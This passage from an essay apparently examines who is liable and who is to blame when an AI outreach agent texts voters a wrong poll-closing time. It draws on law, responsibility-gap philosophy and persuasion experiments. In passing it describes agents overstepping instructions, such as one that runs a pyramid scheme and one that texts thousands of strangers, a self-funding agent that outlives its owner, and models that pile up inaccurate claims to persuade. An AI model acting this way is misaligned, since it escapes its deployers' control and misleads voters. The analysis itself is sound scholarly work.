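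One of the bill's sponsors, the Children's Advocacy Institute at the University of San Diego (2025), compared the defence to that of a negligent dog owner who blames the dog. A separate California statute makes owners pay for dog bites even if they weren't negligent, but AB 316 has no such rule for AI. It would stop a defendant from blaming the AI, but a Californian who missed the vote because of the agent's text would still have no clear claim.

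No court appears to have applied AB 316 yet. That isn't surprising for such a new law against a defence that almost nobody uses.

### Offences that require a guilty mind

Some laws do cover false information about voting, but they generally punish lies, not mistakes. In Virginia, for example, it is a crime to knowingly give a registered voter false information about the time or place of an election with the intent to impede the voter. The agent's message in the polling-hours case contained this kind of false information, but nobody knew it was false or wanted anyone to miss the vote, and criminal law does not recognise the agent as having a state of mind.

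*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) describes a more dramatic case, in which a user tells an AI agent to "make me lots of money" and later finds that it has set up an illegal pyramid scheme. The user didn't intend a crime, the developer didn't foresee one, and a court can't convict the agent. Krook concludes that under a traditional analysis nobody is responsible except any human helpers who knew what was going on.

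That conclusion is too broad, because some offences require only recklessness, which means consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk. Gervais and Nay suggest that courts look at the decision to deploy an agent rather than the moment it does harm. That approach would help a prosecutor in North Dakota, where the ban on false political advertising covers reckless statements, but it would not help a prosecutor in Virginia.

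Prosecutors can sometimes prove knowledge through wilful blindness, which treats deliberately avoiding the truth as knowing it. The defendant must have been aware of a high probability that the fact was true, so failing to open a log out of inattention isn't enough. But if one of the voters the agent texted had written back "I thought it was 8", and a manager who saw the reply had told staff not to look into it, the manager could hardly claim ignorance. Wilful blindness therefore removes only part of the incentive not to check the logs.

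Ayres and Balkin would go further. They would have courts presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Where the law requires a person to have acted recklessly, knowingly or purposely, they would instead require the people who design, maintain and deploy AI programs to act reasonably. They argue that intent requirements exist mainly to protect human freedom. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the Supreme Court required proof of a defendant's state of mind in prosecutions for threats, partly because people who fear punishment for an innocent remark may censor themselves. Programs don't fear punishment, so this reason doesn't apply to them.

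The presumption of intent is of little use when an agent makes an honest error. If the polls had closed at 9 p.m., as the agent's message stated, nobody who followed it would have arrived late. A court would have to ignore everything else known about the agent's goal to find that it intended its own side's voters to miss the election. The presumption works better for an agent that invents a scandal about an opponent, because the damage is foreseeable whether or not the agent "believes" the story.

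The reasonableness standard fits the polling-hours case much better, but it raises a free speech problem. Although a program can't be intimidated, if campaigns risked prosecution for any careless error, some would have their agents refuse all questions about voting, including those they could answer correctly. Ayres and Balkin consider the interests of people who want to receive AI programs' output, and conclude that these don't justify a subjective standard. They say less about a campaign that uses a program to deliver its own political message.

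Making someone pay for carelessness is also different from making them a criminal. Gervais and Nay warn that stretching the guilty mind requirement too far would damage the credibility of criminal law, and they prefer civil liability and regulatory penalties in many cases. Courts probably couldn't stretch the requirement that way by themselves anyway, because judges are supposed to read ambiguous criminal statutes in the defendant's favour. The court in *Amazon v. Perplexity* did so, partly to avoid exposing ordinary users of AI agents to prosecution. A legislature could more safely apply Ayres and Balkin's standard through a civil fine for carelessly sending wrong voting times, places or dates.

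*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes designing AI agents to obey the law. Such an agent might refuse to phone voters without their consent or to impersonate an opponent. But it would still have sent the wrong closing time, because it had no sign that the time was wrong.

### Contracts between the companies

The committee and the vendor can agree in advance who will pay for losses from a bad message. According to Frankfurt Kurnit, a business that deploys an AI agent can ask its vendor for an indemnity, a promise to cover losses caused by malfunctions or unauthorised actions. Vendors try to cap what they owe and make the customer responsible for complying with the law. They are also likely to require human oversight in the contract. If the committee in the polling-hours case had signed such a clause, the vendor could blame the committee for not reading the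 texts. A vendor that advertised its product as needing no manual oversight, as Subtext did with IONCandidate, would find this harder.

None of this binds voters or regulators. A voter who received an unlawful call can sue the vendor under the TCPA whatever its contract says. The contract only determines whether the vendor can recover what it pays from the committee. A committee's indemnity may be worth little, since many campaigns have spent all their money by election day.

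Developers protect themselves through usage policies. OpenAI's October 2025 policy prohibited political campaigning and lobbying. Anthropic relaxed a broader ban on campaign content in September 2025 but still prohibited deceptive political uses and voter targeting. An outreach agent that chose its own recipients from a voter list would probably have violated both policies. Companies can change these rules at any time, and voters can't enforce them.

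If the vendor broke such a policy, the developer could cut off its access, unless the developer had published the model's weights. AB 316 would also allow the developer to argue in court that the vendor was at fault. But a ban on campaign use also shows that the developer expected some customers to try it. Ayres and Balkin think that designers should be responsible for foreseeable misuse, so a policy that the developer never enforced might hurt its defence.

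### Naming a responsible person in advance

Existing doctrines fit a lost vote poorly, so legislatures could decide in advance who pays. The simplest method is strict liability, which Krook proposes for users when the risk is common knowledge and for developers when the danger is to the general public.

The TCPA already works somewhat like this, because it awards $500 for an unlawful call without proof of carelessness or loss. With a similar fixed sum for false voting information, courts would not have to put a dollar value on a vote. At $500 a message, the polling-hours case would cost $2.5 million, and texts would count as much as calls. The likely obstacle is the First Amendment. In *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), the Supreme Court held that states may not impose liability without fault even for defamation of a private person, and judges would probably protect political messages at least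 as strongly. A fixed sum for negligent errors would have a better chance of surviving a First Amendment challenge.

Liability also does little for the injured party if the defendant has no money. The Children's Advocacy Institute observed that an AI system has no liability insurance or bank account, but the volunteer, who could owe $450,000 under the TCPA, may not be much better off. Compulsory insurance would guarantee at least some payment, as it does with cars. Insurers might also require precautions, such as a verified list of polling hours, and charge more for a level-four agent. The most practical way to make the volunteer buy a policy would be for calling services to require proof of insurance before connecting an agent.

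An identifier linking each agent to its owner would help voters and regulators find whoever deployed it. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) suggests registering agents with a trusted authority or giving them a cryptographic identity. This would add little in the main version of the polling-hours case, because the committee is a known organisation with a vendor and a contract. Investigators also traced Kramer's robocalls within days using ordinary telephone records. Identifiers would be more useful against an anonymous volunteer, but she could remove one from open-source software, so they would work only if telephone networks refused to carry messages without one.

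Leibo and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, would go further and give some agents a limited form of legal personhood. They are mainly concerned with agents that have no identifiable owner, such as one that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its owner dies. Their model is maritime law, under which a court can seize a ship and sell it to pay a claim if its owner is out of reach. A court could similarly seize an agent's funds or shut down its software. They don't think this limited personhood requires believing that the agent is conscious or giving it the other rights of a person.

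The comparison with ships has a practical weakness, because a ship is valuable and hard to copy, whereas an outreach agent may own nothing and can be running again on another computer within minutes. Shruti Rajagopalan raises a broader objection in a paper excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026). Corporations, Hindu idols and rivers have all been legal persons, but they have always acted through human officeholders whom the law can find, question and replace. If an AI agent were made a legal person without such an officeholder, a court would have no one to question.

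In the polling-hours case, making the agent a legal person would mostly help the committee, which could then blame a separate entity, as Rivers thought Air Canada was trying to do. Something close to this may already be possible. Gervais and Nay note that in several American states an AI system can lawfully run a limited liability company without continuous human oversight. Someone could put an outreach agent in charge of such a company, leave $100 in its account and let it text voters. Unless a court held the founder personally liable, the voters who sued could recover at most $100 between them.

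## The philosophical dispute over responsibility gaps

A court could order the vendor to pay every misinformed voter $500 for the wrong closing time, which would settle who bears the cost but not who deserves blame. Philosophers have argued for two decades about whether a machine can do harm for which nobody is to blame. The polling-hours case looks like a good example, since nobody chose the wrong time, knew about it or wanted it.

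### Matthias's argument

Andreas Matthias named the problem in his 2004 paper *The responsibility gap*, which starts with ordinary machines. A manufacturer specifies how a device will behave and, through the instructions, passes control of it to the user. Someone who burns down their house with an ordinary candle is therefore responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

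Machines that learn don't fit this division. Matthias imagines a lift in an office tower that adapts to the building's traffic and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings while in use. The general argument has five steps:

1. It is just to blame people for harm only if they knew the relevant facts and had control over what happened.
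2. The makers and users of a learning machine can neither predict nor control what it does in a particular situation.
3. Blaming them for what it does is therefore unjust.
4. The machine itself isn't the kind of thing that anyone can sensibly blame.
5. So when such a machine does harm, sometimes nobody is to blame.

Matthias largely takes for granted that blaming the machine is no solution, and focuses mostly on the loss of control. A conventional programmer writes every instruction and can find and fix every mistake. A neural network stores what it has learned as numbers that nobody can interpret directly, so its makers can only test it and observe what it does. A system that learns by trial and error has to make errors to improve. Society could avoid the responsibility gap by giving up such machines, but Matthias considers this unrealistic.

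Language models fit the argument for a slightly different reason. The model behind an outreach agent has usually stopped learning by the time a campaign uses it, but it is still opaque and may give different answers to the same question, so nobody could have predicted that it would write "9 p.m." to these voters.

Matthias makes two concessions in footnotes. He allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a risky lift without a proper warning, but calls this "a different point". He also accepts that people can predict a machine's errors statistically, but replies that a statistic is no guarantee against error. Later critics often argue that these two points should be central to the argument.

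### Weapons and the wish to punish

Robert Sparrow applied the same reasoning to autonomous weapons in 2007. If such a weapon kills civilians, the programmer may have warned that it would sometimes choose the wrong target, and the commanding officer didn't choose the target. Punishing the weapon would be pointless. Sparrow concluded that using these weapons is unethical, because a just war requires someone who can answer for the deaths. He called this "a minimal expression of respect due to our enemy". Königs (2022) quotes and disputes this passage in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*.

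The excuses also apply to the polling-hours case. The vendor can say it warned its customers that the model makes mistakes, and the committee can say it never asked for a wrong time.

In 2016, John Danaher described a "retribution gap". People often want somebody to suffer for a harm, but when an autonomous machine causes it, there may be no suitable person. They might then pick a scapegoat. Danaher doesn't think mere negligence justifies retribution, as Königs notes, so on his view the polling-hours case could contain a retribution gap even if someone was careless. This seems right, but it isn't very troubling. A voter who found the doors locked has no claim to see a careless campaign manager suffer, but she can fairly criticise him and demand that he put things right.

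### Four gaps, and what each means for voters

Part of the dispute is about what "responsibility" means, as Himmelreich and Köhler (2022), in *Responsible AI Through Conceptual Engineering*, point out. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, separate four problems that the single word tends to hide:

- Culpability gap: nobody deserves blame, because the AI has given everyone involved a legitimate excuse.
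- Moral accountability gap: people can't explain their decisions to one another, as when a doctor can't give a patient the reasons for an AI's diagnosis.
- Public accountability gap: citizens can't get an explanation from public bodies, for instance because a private contractor runs the software and won't disclose how it works.
- Active responsibility gap: the people who design or use AI don't recognise their duty to prevent harm, or lack the ability or motivation to carry it out.

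Matthias's argument is about culpability, but active responsibility probably matters more to voters, because neither blame nor an explanation restores a lost vote. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci distinguish people who don't know they have a duty from people who know but don't fulfil it. The committee could have had both kinds. Its managers may have assumed that the vendor checked the facts, while the vendor assumed that its clients did. A junior employee who realised that someone ought to read the texts may have had no access to the log and no time to ask for it the day before an election.

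When Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss public accountability, they have officials and government agencies in mind, and a campaign committee is a private body. But if enough of one candidate's supporters arrive late at the polls, the election result may change, so even people who never got a text have a reason to want an explanation. Most of the evidence is in the vendor's logs, which the public can't see.

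The moral accountability gap is narrower here than in the doctor's case. Even if nobody can explain why the model wrote 9 instead of 8, the committee can explain why it let the agent discuss voting hours without checking them, which is the explanation most voters would want.

### Many hands

Harm can also seem to be nobody's fault because so many people contributed to it. The political theorist Dennis Thompson, writing about public officials in 1980, called this "the problem of many hands". Helen Nissenbaum applied it to computing in 1996. One of her examples was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, after programming errors, poor testing and other failures by different people. Nissenbaum also criticised the habits of treating software bugs as inevitable and of blaming the computer, both of which would help the vendor in the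 polling-hours case avoid blame.

When many hands contribute to a harm, blame exists but an investigator may struggle to divide it, whereas in a true gap even a complete investigation would find nobody at fault. Many hands can also create a true gap if every contribution is too small to deserve blame, and Santoni de Sio and Mecacci accordingly treat large organisations as an older source of culpability gaps. The contributions in the polling-hours case were not that small, since either the vendor or the committee could easily have prevented the error.

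Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, make the distinction precise. They hold a person responsible for a bad outcome if that person could have prevented it no matter what anyone else did. Suppose the fish in a river die only if two factories both dump their waste. If both do, each could have saved the fish by holding back, so both are responsible, which Jiang and Naumov call diffusion. Now suppose that either factory's waste alone is enough to kill the fish, and the factories decide at the same time. Neither could have guaranteed that the fish survived, so by this definition neither is responsible, and there is a responsibility gap.

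When people decide one after another, each knowing what the earlier ones chose, the definition becomes a formula. Write v₁ to vₙ for the choices of n people, and γ for the statement that nothing forbidden happens. Person i is responsible when

¬γ ∧ ∃vᵢ ∀vᵢ₊₁ … ∀vₙ γ

The forbidden outcome happened, but given the choices already made, person i had an option that would have prevented it no matter what people did afterward.

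The committee meets this condition, because it could have left the agent switched off. The vendor meets it too, if we ignore the possibility that the committee would have rented a similar agent elsewhere. The developer probably doesn't, since the vendor could have built the same product on another company's model. On this account, the polling-hours case is a case of diffusion.

But the definition leaves out fault, as one of the paper's own examples shows. Naumov's uncle braked at a yellow light, and a lorry hit his car from behind. According to the formula, the uncle is responsible for the collision and the lorry driver isn't, because only the uncle could have prevented it. Few people would blame him for stopping. So the formula can show that somebody could have prevented the wrong closing time, but blame also depends on what could reasonably be expected of them.

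In a companion paper, *Higher-Order Responsibility*, Jiang and Naumov (2025) consider people who are responsible for the fact that nobody is responsible. If a conference organiser assigns nobody to review a submission, no reviewer has failed to review it, but the organiser has created the gap. A committee that gives nobody the job of reading its agent's texts is in much the same position. They prove that in a chain of n decision-makers who each act once, somebody is always responsible at some level, up to the nth. The proof assumes that each decision-maker knows what the earlier ones chose, so it is less reassuring when one of them is a language model, whose choices may stay hidden in a log. The responsible party could also be the AI, if it counts as one of the decision-makers.

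### The moral crumple zone

Assigning someone to read an AI agent's messages can produce the opposite injustice. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed for a failure in a complex automated system over which they had little control. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. Her examples include the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, after which much of the attention fell on the operators and pilots.

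Suppose the committee had told one employee to approve all 5,000 messages on the day they went out. At ten seconds each, she would have needed almost 14 hours. After a few hundred plausible reminders she would probably have stopped checking facts, and after the election the committee could have said that a human had approved every message. A candidate the agent supports can end up in a similar position without having hired it, as Chris Taylor might have in Wisconsin.

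A responsibility gap leaves too little blame for the people involved. Attempts to close it can easily create a crumple zone, which puts too much blame on one of them. It therefore matters whether the person who is supposed to answer for an agent has the time and authority to change what it does.

### Does autonomy excuse carelessness?

Peter Königs doubts that anyone has shown when responsibility gaps occur. He defines a gap as a case where nobody is responsible for what an autonomous system does, and the system's autonomy is the reason. He describes an engineer who sends out a self-driving vehicle without trying to identify or reduce the risks, and the vehicle injures bystanders. She couldn't predict or control its movements, yet she is plainly to blame. So gaps can arise only where nobody has been negligent, reckless or malicious.

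Believers in the gap must therefore either say that autonomy excuses even careless people, which is hard to believe, or accept that it doesn't and find behaviour that would be blameworthy with an ordinary machine but is blameless with an autonomous one. The polling-hours case contains no such behaviour. A campaign that used ordinary software to send 5,000 texts that nobody had read would be careless, and it's difficult to see why writing the texts with a less predictable program should make the campaign less blameworthy.

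Königs also argues that any remaining gaps would do little harm. Companies would still have a reason to take precautions, despite fears that they would stop without the threat of blame, because a company that stops is careless, and people can still blame it, punish it and make it pay. Königs adds that making people pay for harm may be fair even when they don't deserve blame.

Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller argue that society already accepts that bridges occasionally collapse through nobody's fault, if the builders took all reasonable precautions. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that whether anyone can set comparable standards of care for AI is the very question in dispute. Their reply is persuasive for a driverless car in unfamiliar traffic. It is much less persuasive for voting hours, because checking with the election office before telling people when the polls close was the standard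 of care long before AI.

In *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”*, Marc Champagne (2025) objects to the idea that a gap could exist and not matter, comparing it to a calamity that doesn't bother anyone. His objection is partly about words, because if a "gap" is the absence of something that ought to be there, it is a problem by definition. Königs anticipated this and said that on such a definition he would deny that gaps exist. The substantive disagreement is about whether harm that no one is to blame for always leaves something morally unresolved. A voter turned away at 8.30 might well feel that it does, though an apology and an honest explanation could supply most of what is missing.

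Danaher later argued in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022) that some gaps are welcome, because machines could relieve people of choices in which every option is terrible. The argument may have merit in a hospital, but it doesn't help the committee, because looking up a closing time involves no such choice.

Daniel Tigard goes further than Königs and denies that technology creates a responsibility gap at all. In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), he describes responsibility as a flexible practice that can take in new kinds of technology. People can attribute a mistake to a machine, correct it and restrict what it does, while still asking the humans around it to explain themselves. On the evening of the election, the committee could record that the agent is unreliable about voting hours and bar it from discussing them. That would protect next year's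 voters, but this year's voters would still want a person to answer them, and Tigard's flexible practice works only if someone gives them that answer.

### Commanders and subordinates

Johannes Himmelreich's 2019 article *Responsibility for Killer Robots* disputes a different premise of the argument, that commanders lack control over whether autonomous weapons do harm. A commander doesn't aim each soldier's rifle either, but being in command can be enough to make him responsible for what his soldiers do. The committee is in a similar position because it set the agent's goal, supplied the voter list and could have cancelled the outreach.

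One objection is that soldiers and volunteers understand things that software may not. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, explain that a manager who delegates to a person relies on that person's training and on shared assumptions, and can check them by talking to the person. A volunteer told to raise turnout knows not to guess at poll closing times. Someone in charge of an AI agent has to spell such things out beforehand. This difference from military command increased what the committee had to do, so it doesn't excuse the committee for having done nothing.

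### Gaps in control

Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp (2023) argue in *The risks of autonomous machines* that philosophers have been worrying about the wrong gap. In their view, when a machine does harm, either nobody deserves blame, as in any pure accident, or somebody deserves it indirectly. A drunk driver may be unable to avoid a pedestrian at the moment of the crash, but he is to blame because he could have chosen not to drive. With a machine, the indirect blame may fall on someone far from the scene, such as a negligent engineer.

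In a later article, *Artificial agents*, Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024) claim that the idea of a responsibility gap is incoherent. They define a gap as a case in which blame is fitting but no human can be blamed. If blame is fitting, they argue, there is a reason to blame someone. Nobody can have a reason to do the impossible, so blaming someone must be possible, which contradicts the condition that no human can be blamed.

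The argument is valid, but it works only against that definition. Matthias didn't need to claim that blame was fitting, because he held that blaming anyone would be unjust and that this was itself a serious problem. The point about indirect blame is a much stronger objection to his argument, because it explains how people can be at fault for events they couldn't control at the time.

It also closes an apparent loophole. If a consultant set up a level-four agent hoping it would spread lies about voting without being told to, he would be to blame for setting it up that way. So would a developer or vendor who did the same.

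Veluwenkamp and Hindriks call the remaining problem a control gap. A machine can't respond to moral reasons, but its makers should build it to behave as if it did, at least well enough to keep the risk to others acceptable. If it falls short, the people who made its operation possible have a duty to close the gap, for example through better engineering or closer human control. An outreach agent has a control gap if it can tell 5,000 people when to vote but can't distinguish a verified time from an invented one. The risk was unacceptable because a short list of official hours would have removed most of it.

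Their examples of the people who share this duty are designers, engineers, manufacturers and regulators. The list omits customers, who matter a great deal in political outreach. As the customer, the committee chose the agent's goal and decided to do without a reader, so it belongs on the list.

*What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025), also by Veluwenkamp, proposes replacing the concept of a responsibility gap with two others, misaligned control and "epistemic" gaps. The change would help with anonymous senders. In one of Krook's scenarios, an agent commits a crime for a user whom nobody can identify. Someone may be fully to blame even though nobody can say who, and solving that problem requires better tracing rather than a new theory of blame.

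### Taking responsibility for what an agent did

A person might be able to fill a responsibility gap by voluntarily taking responsibility. Champagne and Tonkens (2015) proposed that a military commander accept responsibility in advance for whatever an autonomous weapon does. Kiener (2022) grants for the sake of argument that gaps exist and asks whether people can bridge them at will, much as they can give permission just by saying yes. He rejects the idea that someone can volunteer for blame or punishment, but he thinks a person can choose to become answerable, even after the harm has happened. Being answerable means owing those affected an explanation and a response.

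David Kloiber did something like this when he claimed his AI-written letters as his own, and so did Movement Labs after its polling information turned out to be wrong. Such statements matter only if the speaker can act on them. A passer-by can't take responsibility for the committee's texts, and a press officer with no access to the logs can do little more than apologise. If the committee had an intern accept responsibility, it would be making her a crumple zone, even though she consented.

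Trystan Goetze argued in 2022 that computing professionals can be vicariously responsible for what their systems do, whether or not they volunteer to take responsibility, because they are morally entangled with those systems. Similarly, a parent whose child breaks a neighbour's window may have done nothing wrong, but would be wrong to walk away. Goetze's claim is about moral responsibility, which is distinct from vicarious liability in law. It fits the vendor's engineers, who would bear some responsibility even if they had worked carefully. It also fits the committee, arguably better, because the agent was speaking on its behalf.

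The 2026 paper by Baum and colleagues, including Kiener, develops an account of answerability for AI agents. Their example is an agent that handles a research leader's correspondence, dozens of items an hour. Approving each item would defeat the purpose of delegating the work, so they want her to set out beforehand what the agent is for, what it may not do, what it should weigh and when it must ask her. She then reviews what it did and revises these instructions. An outreach agent could have one rule against stating any voting time that isn't on the official list, and another that sends all other questions about voting procedure to a person.

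If harm happens anyway, the person in charge is answerable even if they were not at fault. The philosopher David Shoemaker objects that people can answer only for what they had an opportunity to avoid. Kiener replies that the person in charge had that opportunity earlier, when they could take precautions against that type of harm. Someone who took good precautions can then justify what they did or offer an excuse, and only someone who can do neither is open to blame. Several parties can be fully answerable at once, so Baum and colleagues expect an abundance of responsibility instead of a gap. They also say that people should hold off using a system that can't be made open to this kind of oversight.

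This is the most practical of the proposals, but it doesn't refute Matthias. If everyone took proper care, somebody owes an explanation, but there is still nobody to blame. The proposal also doesn't cover who should pay. It applies to a single person in charge of an agent, and Baum and colleagues say it would need more work before it applied to an institution. It therefore suits the lone volunteer better than the committee, where it might be unclear who owes the voters an explanation.

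### Choosing a sender that nobody can predict

The original argument is weakest on how much people must know and control before they can be to blame. If they must know the particular error in advance, the committee is innocent, but so is a drunk driver who doesn't know which pedestrian he will hit. That requirement is too strict. A sensible version resembles the test for negligence, which requires only that people could have foreseen and avoided that kind of harm.

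On that version, the premise about prediction and control fails. Anyone renting a language model in 2026 could predict that it might get a closing time wrong, even if nobody could predict that it would give 9 as the closing time. The vendor could have controlled the risk by supplying the official hours, and the committee could have done so by reading the texts. All 5,000 messages contained the same mistake, so checking any one of them would have revealed it.

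Matthias's remark that a statistic is no guarantee is true of a single message, but it's less convincing for someone who decides to send thousands. Suppose each message independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of giving a wrong time. The chance of at least one error among 5,000 messages would be 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or more than 99%. A campaign that accepts those odds can be almost certain that at least one voter will receive a wrong time, even though it can't predict which one.

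Starting a machine is not enough to make someone blameworthy for what it does. Calderonio (2025), in *The Start Button Problem*, imagines an automated car factory that does nothing until a person presses a button. One day a part is missing, and the robots change the car's design to work around it. Calderonio denies that the robots decided anything, because they were only executing a program, but concedes that it may be too much to hold the person who pressed the button responsible for everything that follows. The committee also started its machine, but it is blameworthy because it knew, or should have known, that the machine sometimes invents facts, and it let the machine talk to voters about an election unchecked.

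Carelessness is a lesser charge than lying to voters, and luck can hide it. Another committee might have rented the same agent and been just as careless, but had nobody to apologise to because the agent happened to write "8 p.m." The vendor probably deserves more of the blame than the committee, because it knew the product better and could have fixed the fault for every client at once. The developer, which may not have known that anyone was using its model for this, deserves much less.

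### When nobody is to blame

A responsibility gap becomes more plausible the less careless the people involved are. Suppose the vendor gives the agent the official polling hours and tests it with thousands of questions. A committee employee reads a sample of its texts every hour and can stop it at once. The agent still wrongly tells 40 voters that the polls close at 9, because of a fault that no reasonable test would have found.

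Königs's objection no longer applies, since everyone took care. Whether this is a gap or just an accident depends on the definition. Himmelreich holds that there is a gap if nobody is responsible for what the machine did but a human who did the same would have been. A trained volunteer who had the correct time in front of her and told 40 voters the wrong one would normally deserve some blame, so this case would count as a gap. Königs replies that it depends on which volunteer one imagines, because she might have had an excuse. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks think the machine should be compared with a young child, whom nobody blames, rather than with an adult, and by that comparison there is no gap.

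The case is also stronger if the deployer's request is more innocent. Say the volunteer asks her agent to remind three friends to vote, and it finds a voter list and texts 5,000 strangers. She didn't choose to use a mass sender, whether predictable or unpredictable. How good her excuse is depends on what people generally know about agents that go beyond their instructions, and on why she had given this one access to a texting service.

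The most plausible gap involves an agent that keeps running after its owner dies, like the self-funding one that Leibo and colleagues describe. The volunteer might have built such an agent to remind people to vote, and correctly told it that the polls closed at 9. If the state moved closing time to 8 some years after her death, the agent would still tell voters 9. The many people around the world who wrote the program never knew what she used it for.

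Someone could still blame her for building an agent with no end date. But suppose she did set one, and an obscure fault erased it. Then it's hard to name anyone who did wrong, and Matthias's conclusion looks right. Even this gap wouldn't last long. Once the texting service gets its first complaints and can see what the account is doing, leaving the agent connected is a decision, and the people who make it can be to blame for what happens next.

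### Does a message need someone behind it?

If the committee's agent had written "8 p.m.", five thousand voters would have received an accurate and useful reminder that no person had written or read before it was sent. Nobody would have been harmed, but perhaps something would still be wrong with it.

Sparrow's argument about respect suggests why. If even an enemy is owed someone who answers for the decision to kill him, a citizen might be owed someone who means what a campaign tells her. Königs's reply to Sparrow also applies here. He argues that what an action expresses depends partly on convention, that there are other ways to show respect, and that the practical benefits can matter more. Most voters would surely prefer a correct reminder from a machine to a wrong one from a sincere volunteer. Candidates have also never written all their own letters, but a person did write them, and a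 volunteer who improvises on the doorstep at least knows what she said.

Promises test this question better than polling hours do, because a closing time is right or wrong whoever states it, while a promise depends on who makes it. An agent might tell a voter that its candidate will fight the closure of her local hospital, without anyone at the campaign ever learning of the conversation. If the campaign considers itself bound by what the agent says, it may be bound by hundreds of commitments it never thought about, some of them contradictory. If it doesn't, the voter has a promise that nobody at the campaign made, even if the candidate already opposes the closure and she loses nothing by believing it. She can't later ask him why he changed his mind, because he never decided to fight the closure. Elections depend on voters being able to ask such questions, which is what Santoni de Sio and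 Mecacci mean by moral accountability.

Requiring a person to approve every message would meet the objection, but at the volumes vendors describe, the main result would be tired employees who take the blame for mistakes. Printing a name at the bottom of each message would be easy, but it could turn into what Baum and colleagues call oversight theatre. It would be more workable to require a named person with authority over the campaign to agree in advance to honour or publicly correct whatever the agent tells voters. That person would need access to the log and the power to switch the agent off, and voters should be able to get a copy of their own conversations. Giving the agent an official list of voting hours would cover most of the risk on that subject. When discussing promises, the agent would have to keep to positions the candidate has taken and tell the voter when it has no record of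 one.

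## Tests and incidents: what agents do that nobody asked for

Whether the vendor and the committee in the polling-hours case were careless depends partly on what they could have foreseen. Lawyers consider this when they assess negligence, and philosophers do when they apply the knowledge condition. The question is which specific mistakes a particular developer, vendor or campaign had reason to expect, because everyone knows that language models, like volunteers, make mistakes. By the 2026 elections, experiments and real incidents had made this question much easier to answer.

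### Persuasion and accuracy

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports three experiments in which 76,977 UK adults talked about politics with one of 19 language models. The model tried to persuade each participant to take a particular side on an issue drawn from a list of 707. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared their final ratings with those of a control group that had no such conversation.

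The persuasive conversations lasted nine minutes on average and typically moved opinion by 9.4 points. In a follow-up a month later, 36 to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained. GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in a conversation than in a 200-word written message, which gives campaigns a reason to use an agent that can reply rather than a letter like David Kloiber's.

The researchers then looked at what made a model more persuasive. Personalisation, which outreach vendors advertise heavily, added less than half a point. Telling the model to supply facts and evidence helped much more, moving opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a model told only to be as persuasive as it could.

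Many of those facts were wrong. Hackenburg and colleagues used a language model with web search to check 466,769 claims, and its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. Overall, 81% of the claims scored above 50 out of 100 for accuracy. But when the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to concentrate on facts, the accurate share of its claims fell from 78% to 62%. The model was also making over 25 claims per conversation instead of fewer than 10, so it may have run out of true ones. A campaign manager who tells an agent to use plenty of facts and evidence presumably means it as a precaution, but with this model the instruction would have made a larger share of the claims inaccurate.

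The researchers also compared different ways of training and instructing the models:

| Change | Persuasion, in points | Share of accurate claims, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing whichever reply a second model predicts will persuade most (Llama models) | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| OpenAI's newer training of GPT-4o (March 2025 compared with August 2024) | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Training on earlier conversations that had persuaded people (Llama models) | +0.3, possibly chance | +4.9 |
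| Telling the largest Llama model to make up information | −0.7, possibly chance | −2.5 |

Choosing replies by their predicted effect is roughly what a vendor would do if it used voters' reactions to improve its agent. This reduced accuracy only slightly on its own, but such effects can add up. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combinations of model, instructions and training would move opinion by 15.9 points. Conversations using these combinations averaged 22.1 checkable claims, 29.7% of them inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16% across all conditions. That is six or seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of about one.

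Telling Llama to make things up produced more falsehoods but didn't make it more persuasive. So the false claims look like a by-product of packing in information, and a campaign could spread falsehoods that it didn't want and that didn't help it. Training on successful conversations made the Llama models more accurate with no measurable loss of persuasion, so a vendor can't assume that every improvement in accuracy will make a model less persuasive.

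Lin, Czarnek and colleagues studied opinions of candidates in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), published in Nature the same month. Their four experiments covered the 2024 US presidential election, the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, and a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelics. In the US election experiment, more than 2,000 people talked for about six minutes with a chatbot that favoured either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. According to Bailey and Torres' *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (2025), the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris. The shifts in Canada and Poland were larger, around 10 points. About a third of the effect lasted more than a month.

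These chatbots also persuaded mainly with factual claims, and again some were wrong. Vargiu and Nai (2025) stress in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that the errors were more common when a chatbot supported the political right. In a comment quoted by Nature Asia (2025), they add that explicit instructions to be truthful didn't prevent this. Kloiber's code of conduct for his letter-writing app didn't keep errors out of the letters either. The uneven error rate is also a problem for a vendor with clients in both parties, because testing one client's agent may reveal little about the accuracy of another's.

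### What a vendor should have expected

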